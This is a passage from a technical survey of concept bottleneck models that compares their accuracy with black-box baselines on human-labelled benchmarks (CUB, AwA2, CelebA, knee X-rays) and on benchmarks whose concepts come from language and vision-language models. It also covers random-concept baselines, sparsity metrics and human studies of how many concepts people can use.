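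Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) is the successor to the 2009 dataset that Lampert and colleagues used. It has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, labelled with 85 attributes such as "stripes", "flippers" and "plains". People rated how well each attribute fits each kind of animal, so these labels are class-level too. Some attributes, such as "fierce", describe how an animal behaves more than how it looks, and a model probably predicts them by recognising the animal. Researchers built the dataset to test recognition of kinds of animals that were missing from the training images, but papers on concept models usually split the photographs at random, so every kind of animal in the test set also appears in training.

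A commercial labelling company assigned CelebA's 40 attributes to each of its roughly 200,000 photographs, so the attributes are instance-level. The dataset has no standard class label for concept models, so researchers make one from the attributes. How complete the concepts are therefore depends on which attributes researchers use to make the label and which they give to the model.

### The original comparison on X-rays and birds

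Koh and colleagues compared the three ways of training a CBM with three models that predict the label directly. The first, the standard black box, has the same layers as the CBM but no concept loss. The second has neither the concept loss nor the narrow layer with one unit per concept. The third, the multitask model, predicts the concepts alongside the label, but the label prediction doesn't pass through them.

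| Model | X-ray task RMSE | X-ray concept RMSE | Bird task error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard black box | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Black box without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
| Multitask model | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

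On the X-rays, the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the black box. The difference of 0.023 is larger than the variation between runs, but it is small on a scale from 0 to 3. The extra annotations, rather than the bottleneck, could explain the whole improvement, because the multitask model learned from the same annotations and its error was within run-to-run variation of the CBMs' error.

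On CUB, all three CBMs did worse than the standard black box. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable and conclude that there is no trade-off overall, which is a generous reading. The joint model made 14% more mistakes than the black box, and the independent model made 37% more. The joint model was also 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the multitask model, which had the same annotations.

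The two black boxes made almost the same number of mistakes, so passing the image through only 112 numbers did not by itself reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell only when those numbers also had to match the named concepts.

The black box's concept errors in the table come from linear probes, simple models that Koh and colleagues fitted afterwards to predict each concept from the network's activations. On the birds, the probes had an average F1 of 0.77, against 0.92 for the CBMs. On the X-rays, the correlation between predicted and true concepts was 0.72 for the probes and 0.84 for the CBMs. A self-explaining neural network, which encourages interpretable features without naming any, did about as badly as the black box, with a concept RMSE of 0.676. These results give good reason to train models on the concepts in these datasets when concept accuracy matters.

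Koh and colleagues varied the concept weight $\lambda$ to trace the frontier between task error and concept error. They found a trade-off mainly on CUB, where the black box and the joint models with a low concept weight had the lowest task errors. But at the weight they chose for their main results, the joint model had lower task and concept error than the independent and sequential models. This is probably because CUB's concepts are labelled by class. The species determines every concept, so learning to tell species apart also helps the network predict the concepts.

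### Fewer images and unfamiliar backgrounds

The sequential X-ray model matched the black box with about a quarter of the training data, roughly 5,300 images instead of 21,340. But it used more labels, about 59,000 compared with 21,340, because each X-ray needed labels for ten concepts as well as a grade. Koh and colleagues point out that this can still be a good exchange in medicine, because having a doctor add a few annotations to an X-ray they are already looking at costs less than recruiting another patient.

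The benefit was much smaller on the bird dataset. The joint CBM and the black box were more accurate than the other two CBMs at every sample size, and the joint CBM was only slightly more accurate than the black box when images were scarce. Koh and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best on the full dataset, so these curves may understate how accurate some models can be with less data.

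Concepts helped more when the backgrounds changed. To make the TravelingBirds dataset, Koh and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background. They gave each species its own kind of background during training, so that all robins might appear against the sky, then shuffled the backgrounds among the species at test time. The black box got 62.7% of the labels wrong, compared with 49.6% for the sequential CBM and 48.2% for the independent and joint CBMs.

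The CBMs had an advantage because species share concepts. Each of the 112 attributes belongs to at least ten species, so during training it appears against at least ten kinds of background. The background is therefore a less reliable predictor of an attribute, such as a red wing, than of a species. But the CBMs' concept error was about 7%, twice as high as on the original photographs, which suggests that the concept predictors also relied somewhat on the background.

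The test is deliberately extreme, since few real datasets have a background that identifies the class perfectly in training and is useless at test time. Koh and colleagues warn that an arbitrary set of concepts would not give the same protection. If every concept belonged to only one species, the background would predict the concepts as well as it predicted the label.

### Energy-based, probabilistic and stochastic models

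An ordinary CBM predicts each concept separately, although concepts such as "yellow breast" and "yellow belly" often occur together. Several newer models try to use these connections. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, train three networks that score how well an image, a concept list and a label fit together. A lower score, or energy, means a better fit:

$$E(x,c,y)=E_{\text{class}}(x,y)+\lambda_c E_{\text{concept}}(x,c)+\lambda_g E_{\text{global}}(c,y).$$

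To make a prediction, the model searches for the concepts and label with the lowest total energy. It treats them as continuous probabilities, optimizes them with gradient descent, and then rounds them.

The table shows three accuracies for each model: how often it predicted the label correctly, how often it predicted individual concepts correctly on average, and how often it predicted every concept for an image correctly. The probabilistic CBM represents each concept by a distribution over vectors instead of a single value.

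| Label / average concept / all concepts (%) | CUB | AwA2 | CelebA, 256 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 75.9 / 96.4 / 36.4 | 90.7 / 97.9 / 80.3 | 24.6 / 83.7 / 38.1 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 71.8 / 94.6 / 36.0 | 88.0 / 95.9 / 71.9 | 29.9 / 86.7 / 47.3 |
| Concept embedding model | 79.6 / 96.5 / 39.6 | 90.8 / 97.8 / 79.6 | 33.0 / 86.7 / 45.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 81.2 / 97.3 / 71.3 | 91.2 / 97.9 / 85.4 | 34.3 / 87.6 / 47.8 |

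The third figure supports the theory section's suggestion that mistakes on the bird concepts occur together. If the mistakes were independent, the CBM would get every concept right for fewer than 2% of the birds. It did so for 36.4%, although that share varied by about 7 points between runs. It got about six concepts wrong for each of the other birds.

The energy-based model's concept errors cluster in the same way, but more strongly. It got every concept right for 71.3% of the birds, but averaged ten or eleven wrong concepts for the rest. Its average concept error was less than a point lower than the CBM's. One would expect this pattern from a model that tends to choose one species' complete list of concepts, whether or not the species is correct.

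The energy-based model's higher label accuracy is little evidence of how much accuracy a bottleneck loses, because the model doesn't have a strict one. Its term $E_{\text{class}}(x,y)$ connects the image directly to the label, so the model could predict the correct label even if the concept list were incomplete. At prediction time, Xu and colleagues weighted the class, concept and global energies in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.01, so the global energy, which connects the concepts to the label, had a very small weight. The three energies may differ in scale, so this ratio alone doesn't show how much the concepts affect the predicted label.

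Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, keep the bottleneck and model the connections inside it. For each image, their network predicts a mean for every concept's logit, along with a covariance matrix that describes which logits tend to rise and fall together:

$$\ell\mid x\sim\mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x),\Sigma(x)\big).$$

The model draws many sets of logits from this distribution, converts each set into hard concepts, and averages the resulting label predictions. On CUB it had a label accuracy of 69.9% and a concept accuracy of 95.2%, compared with 67.7% and 95.0% for an ordinary CBM with hard concepts. A simpler version that uses one covariance matrix for all images had a label accuracy of 68.2%.

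Vandenhirtz and colleagues designed their model mainly to make interventions more effective, and conclude that it performs about as well as the alternatives. Its concept probabilities were more trustworthy, with expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence is from its actual accuracy, falling from 2.4% to 1.9%. They compared only concept-based models, so their results cannot show how much the concept layer reduces accuracy. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a covariance matrix to a trained CBM and reports better accuracy than the original.

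### Why scores from different papers are hard to compare

Papers can report very different scores for the same model on the same dataset. For the concept embedding model on CUB, Vandenhirtz and colleagues report 69.6%, Xu and colleagues report 79.6%, and De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, report 81.8%. This 12-point range is far wider than the differences between most of the models these papers compare.

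Some of the difference comes from the image network. Koh and colleagues retrained an Inception-v3 network on the birds, and Xu and colleagues used a ResNet-101. De Santis and colleagues extracted features with DINOv2, a large pretrained network that they left unchanged. The training procedure can also differ. The original procedure for the concept embedding model corrects random concepts during training, but Vandenhirtz and colleagues left this step out so that no model in their comparison was trained specifically for interventions.

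Papers also divide the data differently. After choosing their settings, Koh and colleagues retrained their bird models on the training and validation photographs together, about 6,000 images rather than the 4,796 in the usual training set. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a bird dataset of about 6,000 images in total, split 70–10–20 into training, validation and test sets. It splits AwA2 in the same proportions, while De Santis and colleagues split AwA2 60–20–20.

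Some tables also mix results from different experiments. Xu and colleagues copied the probabilistic CBM's bird and AwA2 scores from the paper that introduced it and ran the other models themselves. The probabilistic CBM's 71.8% on birds is four points below the ordinary CBM's score, but the gap could reflect a different setup.

CelebA scores vary most because papers use the dataset for different tasks. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested models on gender classification, where their black box reached 96.5%. The best model in the table above reached 34.3% on the 256-class task from the theory section. That task also has several versions. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* uses 16,900 of the roughly 200,000 photographs, an average of 66 per class, and gives the model six of the eight attributes that define the label.

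Xu and colleagues write that they used all eight attributes as concepts, which would make the concepts complete. But their CBM got every concept right for 38.1% of the faces and the label right for only 24.6%. If mistakes were independent, a model with an average concept accuracy of 83.7% would get every concept right 34% of the time with six concepts and 24% with eight. The results look more like the six-concept version, although eight concepts could also produce them if mistakes clustered on the same faces. The number of concepts affects how to interpret the scores, because only the six-concept task has the low accuracy ceiling from the theory section.

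### Does the gap depend on completeness?

If missing concepts are the main reason CBMs lose accuracy, the gap between a CBM and a black box should be small when the concepts are nearly complete and large when they are not. The table compares each ordinary CBM with the black box from the same paper. The gap is the black box's accuracy minus the CBM's, in percentage points. For the X-rays, it is the CBM's RMSE minus the black box's, so in every row a negative gap means the CBM did better.

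| Dataset and concepts | Source and model | Task | Concepts | Black box | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee X-rays, 10 concepts (RMSE) | Koh and colleagues, sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 0.441 | −0.023 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | Koh and colleagues, independent | 76.0% | 96.6% | 82.5% | 6.5 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | Koh and colleagues, joint | 80.1% | 96.9% | 82.5% | 2.4 |
| CUB, full list | Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, joint | 80.1% | 93.2% | 82.3% | 2.2 |
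| CUB, full list | Galliamov and colleagues, joint | 70.8% | 95.6% | 91.9% | 21.1 |
| CUB, 112 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, linear | 68.6% | 95.2% | 81.7% | 13.1 |
| CUB, 22 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, linear | 54.6% | 95.9% | 81.3% | 26.7 |
| CUB, 12 of 27 attribute groups | Almudévar and colleagues | 77.6% | – | 77.4% | −0.2 |
| AwA2, full list | Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, joint | 95.4% | – | 96.2% | 0.8 |
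| AwA2, full list | Galliamov and colleagues, joint | 87.6% | 97.9% | 89.3% | 1.7 |
| AwA2, 85 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, linear | 97.6% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 0.0 |
| AwA2, 9 concepts | De Santis and colleagues, linear | 74.2% | 99.3% | 97.6% | 23.4 |
| AwA2, incomplete list | Almudévar and colleagues | 91.1% | – | 91.6% | 0.5 |
| CelebA, gender | Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, joint | 94.7% | – | 96.5% | 1.8 |

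De Santis and colleagues tested the pattern most directly, because they shortened the concept lists and kept the rest of the setup the same. They cut the AwA2 list from 85 attributes to nine (black, gray, stripes, hairless, flippers, paws, plains, fierce and solitary) and the bird list to 22. In their training objective as written, the label predictor learns from the annotated concepts, as in independent training, so it has little opportunity to use leakage.

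The CBM, the concept embedding model and the black box all reached 97.6% task accuracy with the full list of AwA2 attributes. With nine attributes, the CBM's accuracy fell to 74.2%, while the concept embedding model's fell only to 97.4%. On CUB, the shorter list lowered the CBM's task accuracy by 14 points. These drops did not show up in concept accuracy, which barely changed on AwA2 and rose slightly on CUB.

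The AwA2 loss probably comes from animals that have identical values for all nine attributes. The model sizes that De Santis and colleagues report fit this explanation. The full-list model contains a linear formula for each of the 50 animals, but the nine-attribute model seems to contain only about 39. If all the animals were equally common and the model recognised 39 of them perfectly, its accuracy would be 78%, close to the actual 74.2%.

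De Santis and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding a small amount of information. They gave the model two sets of linear formulas and a selector network that uses the image to choose between them. Accuracy with nine attributes rose to 97.3%. On the birds, the same change raised accuracy with 22 concepts from 54.6% to 68.4%, almost matching a single set of formulas with all 112 concepts.

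Even with the full list of 112 concepts, the bird model was still 13 points less accurate than the black box, so completeness can't explain the gap. A more flexible label predictor raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.6% to 70.4%. The more likely cause is that the model predicted the concepts less accurately, getting about five wrong per bird, compared with 0.4 per animal on AwA2.

Long concept lists are especially risky for models that use strict logical rules, and removing concepts can make these models more accurate even though it removes information. De Santis and colleagues tested a model that learns a fixed set of rules and chooses one for each image. With the full concept list, it reached 95.3% to 96.6% accuracy on AwA2 but about 0.5% on CUB, no better than guessing among its 200 bird species. With 22 bird concepts, the same kind of model reached about 61%. Another model, which writes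 a new rule for each image, scored 26.0% on AwA2 with all 85 attributes and 96.6% with nine. De Santis and colleagues explain that when a rule requires many conditions to hold at once, one wrong concept makes the whole rule fail.

In other papers, the gap on CUB depends heavily on training and on the choice of black box. Koh and colleagues' gap shrinks from 6.5 points to 2.4 when they train the two halves of the model jointly. Galliamov and colleagues have the largest gap with the full list of concepts, partly because of the short training and unusually strong black box mentioned in the last section. On AwA2, by contrast, the gap with the full list is below 2 points in all three papers.

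Poorly predicted concepts don't always lower task accuracy. On the knee X-rays, the CBMs' concept predictions explained only about 72% of the variation in the radiologists' grades, yet the models matched or beat the black box. A sign that is hard to see in an X-ray is also hard for a black box to use, so errors in predicting concepts create a gap in task accuracy only if the black box can get more out of the image.

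Xu and colleagues' main results include no black-box model for the 256-class CelebA task. Their concept embedding model can serve as a rough substitute, because its vectors can carry information that the named concepts lack. It beat the ordinary CBM by 0.1 points on AwA2, 3.7 on CUB and 8.4 on CelebA. This order is consistent with the completeness pattern if the CelebA models really had only six concepts, but the support is weak because the tasks also differ in difficulty and the face images were much smaller.

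Almudévar and colleagues' results go against the pattern, probably because leakage kept the gap close to zero for their unpenalised CBM even though the concept lists were incomplete. De Santis and colleagues used a similarly incomplete list of bird concepts but trained the label predictor on annotated concepts, and their gap was 27 points. A large gap after concepts are removed is good evidence that the label depended on them, but a small gap doesn't show that the remaining concepts are enough to predict the label.

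## Benchmarks with concepts generated by language and vision-language models

The benchmarks in the last section all needed people to label the concepts. ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition with 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs, has no such labels, and adding them would be very expensive. Researchers have therefore used language models to generate the list of concepts and vision-language models to identify which ones apply to each image. This allows much larger concept models but leaves researchers without the annotations they need to measure concept error.

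### Building a concept layer without human labels

Most of these methods use CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and their captions. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. A photograph of a zebra and the word "stripes" should have similar vectors, so their similarity can serve as a concept score.

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, convert a network that has already learned its task. They leave its features $f(x)$ unchanged and give each concept a direction $c_i$ in feature space. The concept's score is then

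$$\frac{\langle f(x),c_i\rangle}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2},$$

and a sparse linear layer predicts the class from the scores. If another dataset has labels for the concept, the direction comes from a linear classifier trained on 50 pairs of images with and without it. Otherwise, CLIP's vector for the concept's name can serve as the direction, but only if the network is CLIP's own image encoder.

The label-free CBM of Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, needs no labelled examples and works with any image network. It has four steps:

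1. The language model GPT-3 lists the features that identify each class, the things people usually see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove long phrases, near-copies of class names or of other concepts, and concepts that no training image seems to show.
2. CLIP scores every training image against every remaining concept, while the image network computes its own features for the same images.
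3. A linear layer learns to turn those features into scores that resemble CLIP's.
4. A sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from these scores, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class.

In step 3, let $\bar q$ be one unit's scores on all the training images and $\bar p$ CLIP's scores for the matching concept, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training maximises

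$$\frac{\bar q^{\,3}\cdot \bar p^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar q^{\,3}\rVert\,\lVert \bar p^{\,3}\rVert},$$

where the cube applies to each entry. A score three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while a score one above stays at 1, so the images that show the concept most clearly dominate. Concepts with a similarity below 0.45 on validation images are dropped. The ImageNet model ended up with 4,505 concepts.

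Later methods changed where the concepts and their labels come from. *Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) presents LaBo, which uses whole sentences from GPT-3 as concepts. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) uses Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, and labels a concept as present if Grounding DINO draws a sufficiently confident box around it. *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents PS-CBM, which gives GPT-4o example photographs along with each class name, then merges concepts that CLIP scores in nearly the same way.

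When VLG-CBM and PS-CBM label a training image, they can mark a concept as present only if it is on the list for the image's correct class. If GPT-3 did not list "curved beak" for a species, VLG-CBM labels it absent in every photograph of that species, even when the beak looks curved. These labels therefore contain information about the class, much like the class-level labels of the bird dataset.

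### The accuracy gap

Each cell in the table below gives the percentage accuracy of the black-box baseline, then that of the concept model. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and Places365 is the scene dataset from the section on regularisers.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM, labelled concepts | 88.8 / 77.7 | 70.1 / 52.0 | 61.2 / 58.8 | – | – |
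| Post-hoc CBM, CLIP concepts | 88.8 / 83.3 | 70.1 / 60.0 | – | – | – |
| Label-free CBM | 88.8 / 86.4 | 70.1 / 65.1 | 76.7 / 74.3 | 48.6 / 43.7 | 76.1 / 72.0 |
| PS-CBM | 88.5 / 89.8 | 69.8 / 72.1 | 67.4 / 70.1 | – | 72.6 / 74.0 |

The post-hoc CBM's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 18 points below the original model's with 170 labelled concepts and 10 points below with 527 concepts from CLIP. Yuksekgonul and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the shorter list, which they say is too coarse to separate 100 classes. With eight concepts, the AUC fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on one set of skin-lesion images and from 0.821 to 0.736 on another. The researchers write that eight concepts were enough to match the original model on both sets, which is nearly true of the first, but the loss on the second is substantial.

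The label-free CBM was 4.2 points behind the black box on ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues also trained a sparse layer directly on the network's features, which reached 74.4%. From comparisons like this, they conclude that the concept layer does not reduce accuracy. But the sparse baseline can use only about 30 features per class, while each concept score can combine all the features. This may be why the label-free CBM beat the sparse baseline by almost seven points on CIFAR-100.

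The gap appears to have reversed with PS-CBM, which beat a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on the same CLIP features) on all 11 datasets that Zhao and colleagues tested. On ImageNet, PS-CBM scored 74.0% and the probe 72.6%, while the eight earlier concept models they compared scored between 57.0% and 73.1%.

PS-CBM has the linearity problem described in the theory section, so a linear probe could compute exactly the same predictions. PS-CBM's advantage over the probe must therefore come from how the weights are trained, not from information in the concepts that the probe lacked. The concept labels may discourage overfitting, or the probe may have been less carefully tuned.

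*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* reports a larger gap for a model with the nonlinear concept encoder described in the theory section. With a ResNet-50 image network, this model reached 82.3% on ImageNet100, a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 91.3% for the linear probe. On Places365, the model reached 33.6% and the linear probe reached 47.3%.

The paper narrows these gaps by distillation, which trains the concept model on the probe's predictions as well as the correct labels. If the probe gives a photograph a 70% chance of being a lemon and a 25% chance of being an orange, the concept model learns to predict the same probabilities, which carry more information than the label "lemon" alone. Distillation raised accuracy to 85.5% on ImageNet100 and 35.4% on Places365, closing about 35% and 13% of the gaps, respectively.

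The choice of pretrained models made a bigger difference. On ImageNet100, using SigLIP instead of SAIL as the vision-language model that supplies the concept scores raised the ResNet-50 model's accuracy to 90.1%, 1.2 points below its probe. With a stronger image network, the Perception Encoder, the gap was 0.4 points.

As on the human-labelled benchmarks, differences in backbone make headline scores hard to compare. The best model in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* has an accuracy of 81.6% on the full ImageNet, almost ten points above the label-free CBM, but it uses the Perception Encoder where the label-free CBM uses ResNet-50. Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) report 80.0% on CUB in *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, but they mainly use a large version of CLIP, while the label-free CBM for CUB uses a small ResNet-18.

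Yang and colleagues found that LaBo was 11.7% more accurate than linear probes across 11 datasets when each class had one training image, and about as accurate when there was more data. This fits the theoretical argument that restricting a model helps most when labels are scarce.

### Why concept error is often missing

Measuring concept error for the label-free ImageNet model on just 10,000 test images would take 45 million human judgments. Some of these would be impossible to make from a photograph. For example, Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the generated bird concepts. CLIP's scores also have no natural cut-off for deciding whether a concept is present or absent.

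Researchers often measure agreement with a vision-language model instead. The 0.45 threshold in the label-free method, for example, tests whether a unit's output is similar to CLIP's score for "stripes", so the unit passes even if it reproduces CLIP's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report that PS-CBM's concepts have high CLIP similarity to the images, but they also used CLIP similarity to select those concepts.

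Post-hoc CBMs with labelled concepts do let researchers measure concept error, but usually on the dataset that supplied the concept examples rather than the one where the model has to predict classes. A direction for "striped" may work well on the first and badly on the second. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, learned directions for the same 32 concepts from two photograph collections. Each set detected its concepts reasonably well on its own collection, but the average cosine similarity between directions for the same concept was only 0.08. This doesn't prove that either set was wrong, because different directions can sometimes detect the same property, but it shows how much the explanation depends on the source of the examples.

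*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss directly on synthetic images of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. Concept directions learned from abstract patterns were 98% accurate on such patterns and 77% accurate on the objects, though task accuracy was still 100%.

### Vision-language labels compared with expert labels

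Debole and colleagues used datasets that already had human concept annotations. They gave every method the same human-written concept list, then compared the vision-language models' labels with the human ones. On CUB, Grounding DINO had an average precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90. On the celebrity faces of CelebA, these fell to 0.56 and 0.54. Results were worst on Shapes3D, a dataset of plain coloured solids, where CLIP had a precision of 0.32 and a recall of 0.30. Debole and colleagues suspect that such artificial images are too unlike the models' training data.

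They then trained concept models on each kind of label for three tasks: detecting a red pill, classifying gender and identifying bird species. Each cell gives the F1 score for the task and the average AUC for the concepts.

| Model | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with human labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CBM with labels from LLaVA, a vision-language model | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
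| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

The label-free CBM's task score nearly matched the human-labelled model's on Shapes3D and CUB and exceeded it on CelebA, but its concepts were far worse on all three datasets. On CUB, VLG-CBM had much better concepts than the label-free CBM but a lower task score.

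The concept figures are strangely low, with most of the averages below the 0.5 that random ranking would give. They would make more sense as areas under the precision–recall curve, where random ranking would score only the share of images with the concept. Either way, the human-labelled model scores much higher than the others.

Across the paper's 75 trained models, concept AUC had a rank correlation of 0.86 with disentanglement and −0.76 with a measure of unwanted correlations between concepts, so models with more accurate concepts usually had better separated ones too. The abstract nevertheless concludes that concept accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated. The analysis supports a narrower claim, that task performance is a poor guide to concept quality. Task performance even rose with leakage (a correlation of 0.64). These figures are less certain than a sample of 75 would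 suggest, because the models come from five repeated runs of only 15 combinations of method and dataset, and the repeats gave almost identical scores.

### Random concepts

If a model can predict the class from badly learned concepts, it may also be able to do so from meaningless ones. The theory section explained why this happens in linear models with at least as many concepts as image features, and Srivastava and colleagues put a limit on how much shorter lists can lose. Suppose an image network has $d$ features, and each of $k$ "concepts" is a random mixture of them. Let $w$ be the weights of any linear predictor on the original features. The best linear predictor on the random concepts reproduces its output with an expected squared error of at most

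$$\lambda_{\max}\Big(1-\frac{k}{d}\Big)\lVert w\rVert^2\quad\text{if } k<d,\qquad\text{and } 0 \text{ if } k\ge d,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the features in any direction. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so 2,048 random concepts would lose nothing. The label-free ImageNet model has more than twice as many concepts as that. Schmalwasser and colleagues add that fewer may be enough, since a network's features tend to vary in far fewer than $d$ independent ways.

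Experiments agree with the theorem. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that concept models did only marginally better than the same number of random mixtures. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* used random strings of letters, and then terms from Roman law, as the concepts in a linear concept model, which still scored above 85% on ImageNet100.

In the nonlinear model, replacing the relevant concepts with random words lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, so the choice of concepts matters there. But accuracy was still about 60%, compared with 1% for guessing. A vision-language model's similarity scores for thousands of meaningless words still describe the image, just as distances from enough arbitrary landmarks fix a position on a map.

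A stricter test replaces the trained label predictor with the correct rule for turning true concepts into classes. Schmalwasser and colleagues could run this test on their synthetic objects, which fell into 36 classes.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy, trained predictor | Task accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
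| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random mistakes did little harm because they averaged out during training, but the concept unit learns systematic ones, such as labelling "boat" whenever there is water. Grounding DINO missed many concepts, so its 85% concept accuracy is probably another case of a model scoring well by mostly answering "absent". Simple shapes on a white background are unusually hard for a detector trained on photographs, so the problem may be smaller on real images.

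### Comparing models at a fixed number of effective concepts

Since random concepts work best in large numbers, Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models that use equally few. Their number of effective concepts (NEC) is the average number of nonzero weights per class in the final layer:

$$\text{NEC}=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[W_{ij}\neq 0\big],$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $W_{ij}$ is the weight of concept $j$ for class $i$. A dense layer on 500 concepts has an NEC of 500, and the label-free CBM's is about 30. The table gives accuracies at an NEC of 5.

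| Concepts | CIFAR-100, CLIP | ImageNet, CLIP | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CUB, CLIP | CUB, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| Label-free CBM | 56.5% | 52.9% | 60.3% | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 44.8% | 24.3% | – | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 73.2% | 60.4% | 75.8% |

The methods differ much more in accuracy with the limit than without it. VLG-CBM with ResNet-50 is only three points below the 76.1% that Oikarinen and colleagues report for an unrestricted ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so five concepts per class can be enough to nearly match the unrestricted model's accuracy.

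But the last column shows that a low NEC does not always expose meaningless concepts. Random concepts reached 68.9%, 15 points above the label-free CBM. This ResNet-18 had already learned to tell the 200 species apart, so a few random mixtures of its features per species are probably enough to separate them. The final layer can also pick the five most useful out of 512.

A low NEC also favours concepts that stand for a single class. In PS-CBM, accuracy rose sharply when Zhao and colleagues allowed each class one concept of its own, and levelled off after two. The training labels mark such a concept as present only in images of that class, so its unit can learn to detect the class while keeping the concept's descriptive name. VLG-CBM's labels also allow this.

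Zhao and colleagues propose another measure, which divides accuracy by a penalty for the total number of concepts $m$:

$$\text{CEA}=\frac{\text{accuracy}}{(\log_k m)^{0.25}},\qquad k=\lceil\log_2 C\rceil.$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of yes-or-no concepts that could give every class a different code. The penalty is mild, since going from 100 concepts to 10,000 lowers the score by 16%. Like NEC, the score does not measure whether any concept is correct.

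### How many concepts people can use

A limit on the number of concepts also makes explanations easier to read. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with 125 people recruited online. On average, participants recognised 71.7% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation had 8 concepts, and 56.8% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32. The label-free CBM has 25 to 35 weights per class, which is close to that limit, and an NEC of 5 is well below it.

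Showing only the most important concepts of a larger model can be misleading. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, 49% of the label-free CBM's bird predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's.

Even short explanations may be only slightly more helpful than example images. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, participants predicted the model's output correctly 64.8% of the time with explanations of 8 concepts and 60.0% of the time with example images. Individual results varied by 24 to 30 points around these averages. The study also found that concepts were often harder for a network to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", which were all harder to learn than "bathroom", so the model may not have used them to recognise the room.

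### Concept layers in language models

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same idea to text. It adds a concept layer and a linear prediction layer to a pretrained language model. One version classifies text and the other generates it. The paper reports that both versions match the performance of standard black-box models.

The random-concept results are a reason for caution, because a linear layer on enough meaningless units could also match a black-box classifier. The classification version's faithfulness rating, which was 1.5 times the average for earlier methods, is therefore more relevant to interpretability than its accuracy. Generation is a harder test for a strict bottleneck. Topic and tone can narrow down the next word but rarely determine it, so a model that writes as well as a black box probably needs information beyond a short list of named concepts.

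## Experiments with embeddings and side channels that carry extra information

A strict concept layer loses accuracy when the named concepts omit information the task needs, when the model predicts them badly, or when the label predictor is too simple to combine them. Researchers have tried to recover this accuracy by giving the label predictor more information than one number per concept. Hybrid models add unnamed units beside the concepts, while the concept embedding model (CEM) replaces each concept's number with a vector.

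### Unnamed units beside the concepts

In a hybrid CBM, the label predictor receives the concept values $\hat c$ and a list $r(x)$ of further numbers that have no annotations:

$$\hat y=f(\hat c,\,r(x)).$$

Only the label loss trains these extra units, so they can encode any information that helps predict the label. Ideally, they would learn the missing concepts and leave the named ones free of leakage.

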